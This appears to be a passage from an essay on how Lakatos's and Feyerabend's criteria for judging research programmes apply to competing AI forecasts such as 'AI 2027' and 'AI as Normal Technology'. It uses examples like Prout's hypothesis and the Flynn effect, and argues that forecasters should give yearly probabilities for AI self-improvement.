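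The doubling of Anthropic's pace is also awkward for this view, although it doesn't contradict the core claim, which concerns effects on the wider world. That claim could still hold if AI research sped up a great deal while everything else changed slowly. But a version with no prediction about the speed of research earns no credit either way, like the discontinuity models that had no prediction about AI sales.

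A critical reply from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that is not evidence against its predictions. A stronger criticism is that "normal" is a very broad term if it includes electricity, which changed almost every industry. The essay's claim that change will not be sudden is precise enough to test, but its claim that the eventual result will be normal is much less precise.

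Neither programme has superseded the other by Lakatos's standard. *AI 2027* correctly predicted a large speed-up of research that few readers of *AI as Normal Technology* would have expected. But nothing outside the laboratories yet looks like the sudden change that Narayanan and Kapoor rule out.

### No time limit

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised the standard objection in the same volume as Lakatos's essay. Lakatos lets a struggling programme continue because it may recover, but he doesn't say for how long. Feyerabend argued that without a time limit, no one ever has to abandon a programme, and that supporters can always object to any limit by asking, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

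Theories that seem refuted are sometimes vindicated decades later. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists kept measuring weights that didn't fit, and in 1860 Jean Stas, one of the most careful of them, declared the idea baseless. Around 1910 physicists began to find that many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights, which chemists could not separate, so the weights that didn't fit were averages. Prout's idea became a foundation of atomic theory, although anyone who had set a forty-five-year limit for it would have abandoned it.

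Lakatos misjudged a research programme. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, argued that the programme of explaining IQ differences between groups by their environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much from one generation to the next for heredity to explain the rise, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Lakatos answered Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. He held that a philosopher can say a programme is doing badly, but scientists may continue with it as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend thought this left the rules with no force, because philosophers could criticise a programme but not require anyone to abandon it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

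An undated trigger makes the theory even harder to test. Someone who expects self-improvement "eventually" can wait for it indefinitely, and Lakatos sets no deadline for a programme to succeed. Adding conditions to a forecast can extend the wait. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The group announced this openly and had good reasons for it, but Lakatos observed that a theory can survive any test if its supporters may blame failed predictions on an outside influence. To prevent this, forecasters would have to say beforehand how many months of delay they would attribute to a given slowdown.

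Once AI can do its own research, the wait to test the programme is limited, because its core predicts results within a few years. Before then, only dates given by proponents can limit the wait. If they give a yearly probability for the trigger, nobody has to choose a day to abandon the programme. Five more years without self-improvement would cut the odds favouring a model with a 10% yearly rate over one with a 2% rate by about a third. A government could reduce its preparations in proportion and expand them again if the evidence changed, which it couldn't do with a forecast that gave neither a date nor a rate.
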